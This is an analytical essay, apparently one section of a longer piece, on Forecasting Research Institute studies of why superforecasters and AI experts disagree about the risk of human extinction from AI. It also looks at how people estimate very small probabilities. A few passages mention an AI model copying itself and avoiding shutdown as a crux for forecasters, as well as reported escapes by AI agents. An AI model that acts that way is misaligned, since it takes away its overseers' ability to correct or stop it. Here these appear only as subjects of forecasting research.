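In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about control, having participants estimate when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The median estimate was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Displacement need not be bad for people, but the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. They seem to have been reassured about this century mainly because they expected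 the change to be slow, which is less reassuring than expecting people to stay in control permanently.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Any conclusion from these forecasts also depends on whether people can tell one small probability from another. FRI tested this on several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI, between the superforecasters' and the experts', and 5% from any cause. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that FRI later showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, and their median fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

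The AI figure had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although no one had learned anything new about AI. FRI had also switched from percentages to odds, so the examples may not explain the whole drop. AI's share of the total rose only from two-fifths to half. The respondents may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compared with other risks but almost no idea how large any of them was.

The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000. An estimate of one in 15 million for all causes together is about 650 times lower, which is hard to believe unless the natural risk is much smaller than they thought.

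In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest of the reference odds, and several people chose the lowest number remaining. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. But people can also use a much larger number to mean the same thing. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that its earlier survey of Americans also had a median of around 15% for AI extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

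As of Karger's September 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the reference odds on superforecasters or experts. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in either group. Most of the experts had thought about the risk before the tournament, so they had less need to make up a number on the spot. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, and their median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 shows that they will use tiny numbers without prompting.

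But XPT participants may have been swayed by examples too. The background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the experts' first private median was 6%. The superforecasters' answers for 2100 also varied enormously. Some answered zero, and among the rest the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The median doesn't show this spread, since it stays the same whether a very low answer is one in a million or one in a trillion. Even if the effect were a thousandth as large as in the public survey, it would lower the experts' forecast 600-fold, from 3% to 0.005%.

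The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so short-run accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of small risks to trust. Researchers can test different ways of asking for such estimates on rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning. Karger said that an early experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, though with only a few hundred people so far. Improving methods for low-probability forecasts is one of the Forecasting Research Institute's priorities for the next tournament. Until researchers have tried better methods on the XPT's two groups, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast is stronger evidence that they thought extinction unlikely than that they could distinguish a 0.38%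 risk from a 0.038% risk.

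## Why the gap survived the debate

Before participants saw one another's forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end of the tournament, both medians had fallen, to 0.38% and 3%. Because the experts' median fell further, the gap more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but their median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

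In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that persuasion was "largely a wash". The narrowing of the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if each forecast is treated as independent, but people who argued in the same team for months don't forecast independently. The experts may also have been reacting to news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

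Superforecasters moved closer to one another on some questions. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of their estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could account for that increase.

Karger, who read the debates as they happened, described two kinds of exchange. In one, somebody pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised a forecast. In the other, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion made no progress. There were few overlooked facts to point out about AI extinction, so much of that argument was about whose judgment to trust.

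### Thin debate, anchors and confirmation

Some participants thought there had hardly been a debate. In comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion, and that its quality was barely above what is normal on the internet. Another lost interest in the first round, when nobody, including the commenter, got a conversation going. A biology expert had gone along with everyone else's forecasts on AI.

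People on both sides also complained that the worried side didn't know the subject well enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought AI was underhyped but had been "unprepared to explain why", and who hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. A less worried participant wrote on the blog that most of the worried people they met had only a surface-level understanding of the field. These are only a few people who chose to comment, so their experience may not be typical. If it is, many superforecasters never heard the case for high risk from someone who could defend it well.

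Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, is a weaker explanation. The 5% estimates in the background material may help explain the experts' first median, but superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%. Anchoring could still have affected the experts more if they were more inclined to treat published estimates as informed, as Karger's example of the argument over Ord suggests. But it doesn't explain why the experts then halved their forecast.

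In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if people were Bayesians, who revise a belief according to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another. To go from 0.38% to 3%, a Bayesian needs evidence about eight times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in a world where it won't. People can seek confirmation more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. Karger and colleagues also point out that the most worried participants misjudged other people's views and made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

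Extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of this. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people, some decades from now, would also give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The lack of movement probably isn't much of a puzzle either. Participants mostly exchanged arguments, and it's hard to say how much more likely anyone would be to hear a plausible argument about shutdown if it were correct than if it were subtly wrong, so a careful Bayesian might barely change their forecast. Superforecasters also get no more feedback about 2100 than experts do, so confirmation bias could have kept either group from changing its forecasts.

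### Whether they disagreed about dates

Disagreement about timing could in principle explain the whole gap. If superforecasters expected dangerous AI only after 2100, they could have shared all the experts' fears and still given a tiny probability of extinction by 2100.

The superforecasters expected AI to develop more slowly than the AI experts did. Participants forecast when a single system could pass a two-hour test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' range of 2035 to 2120 overlapped heavily with the experts' range of 2029 to 2100.

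The groups seemed further apart on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.75%, and the five AI experts who answered put it at 25%. But when FRI asked 23 AI experts the same question in its closing survey, their median was only 5%, so the gap may have come from a few unusual respondents.

Respondents to the closing survey also estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, and the chance of extinction if AGI had arrived by then. The table compares the answers Hadshar reports with the same people's tournament forecasts.

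| Median | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| AI extinction by 2100 (tournament forecast) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI may not have raised superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction at all, although Hadshar concludes that it more than quadrupled them. The survey question, as she quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction" and didn't mention a cause, so someone who took it literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from all causes were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as each group's median when assuming AGI. If respondents read the question literally, the apparent increase may come only from comparing extinction from AI with extinction from all causes.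 The match could be a coincidence, especially for the experts, because their 6% for all causes includes answers from specialists in other fields. Many respondents probably did think of AI, since they had just been told to assume AGI, but the medians don't show how many.

If they all did, dates explain little of the gap. The superforecasters' 0.225% would then consist of a 13% chance of a world with AGI by 2070, where the risk is 1%, and an 87% chance of a world without it, where the risk must be about 0.11%:

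0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%

The same calculation for the AI experts gives a risk of 6% with AGI by 2070 and about 1% without it. If superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI but kept their own estimates of the risk with and without it, their forecast would rise only to 0.29%. If they kept their own 13% chance of AGI but adopted the experts' risk estimates, it would rise to about 1.7%, most of the way to the experts' 2%.

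These answers are rough. Superforecasters put the chance of a year of 15% growth at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and AI experts put it at 15% and 5%. Both pairs are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. FRI didn't reward accuracy in the closing survey, and participants didn't discuss their answers.

### A second attempt, with more time

If the gap survived because the debate was thin, a better debate should have narrowed it. FRI tried one in April and May 2023, in the study of 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between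 them doesn't show how far apart any wider groups are.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Sceptics read essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which both had to summarize the other's views and look for the cruxes of their disagreement.

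The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had responded more to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics had little to do with at least half of these changes.

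Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: the two sides hadn't understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things later on, or they had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

Misunderstanding alone does not seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could list the other's main arguments in terms close to the other's own. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarized the worried side's case, they left out its argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both sides listed the sceptics' corresponding argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

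That omission may matter more than the arguments both sides got right. If an outcome requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. Someone who thinks extinction requires five such steps will put its probability at 3%, while someone who thinks survival requires them will put extinction at 97%. They could discuss the individual steps for months without noticing that they disagree about which outcome happens by default.

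### The crux on self-replicating AI

To find out whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and forecast 33 of them. Participants estimated the chance that each would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

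The sceptics' numbers help explain why this is so little. They gave the finding only a 1% chance, so for their estimate of the risk to stand at 0.1% now and rise to 1% if the finding comes, it must fall to about 0.091% if it doesn't:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

The skeptics were almost sure their estimate would hardly change, although one unlikely finding would change it a great deal. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without that finding.

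Small expected changes don't imply stubbornness. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because that would imply a present estimate above 0.1%. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so its results don't show how far people would move if several surprises happened together.

The question runs until 2030, and it isn't settled by the escapes of AI agents in 2026 or by METR's measure of how long a software task a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Such skill might help a model copy itself, but to settle the question METR would need to test copying and resistance to shutdown directly.

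Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence. That inference is reasonable for each person, but it can keep a whole group from changing its view, because everyone may be waiting for someone else to do so first.

### Slow change and long arguments

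The groups were closer about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worried participants 40%, of severe harm over the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. At a constant annual risk, the sceptics' 30% would amount to about 2.7% by 2100. That is far above their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, though the thousand-year question also covers less extreme harm.

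The two groups disagreed about how quickly very capable AI would lead to disaster. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps were much use for forecasting. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight. This difference might reflect their general outlooks, or only the side each was defending. A commenter on FRI's summary argued that anyone who predicts an unprecedented change has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade a group of proven forecasters, that is strong evidence against it.

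The reply is persuasive if skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to judging arguments about AI. The XPT's short-run questions offer a partial check. The two groups' similar overall accuracy hides opposite errors. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
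| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median year for Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected carbon-capture plants to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was about 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected slower change than the specialists did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI. The four AI results all reflect unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, so they count for less than four separate failures would. They still weaken the case for trusting a general expectation of slow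 change when forecasting AI.

Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to their beliefs about risk. Karger had expected an unclear result like this in 2024, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given similar short-run forecasts, which left little room for one group to be more accurate than the other.

### The newer surveys

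Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of AI. In spring 2026, FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters, when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These dates aren't directly comparable with the XPT's, which were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, because the panel has different members and defines AGI differently. But superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did.

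Superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about smaller AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. An XPT catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as that 50-death minimum. The median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe on the XPT's scale by 2100 if AI progressed slowly, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. FRI's announcement gives no superforecaster median for that question.

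The superforecasters' 2022 answers suggest that expecting AGI sooner would not be enough to raise their estimates of extinction risk to the experts' level. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, a figure that may include causes other than AI. The AI experts had put the chance from AI alone at 3% without assuming AGI.
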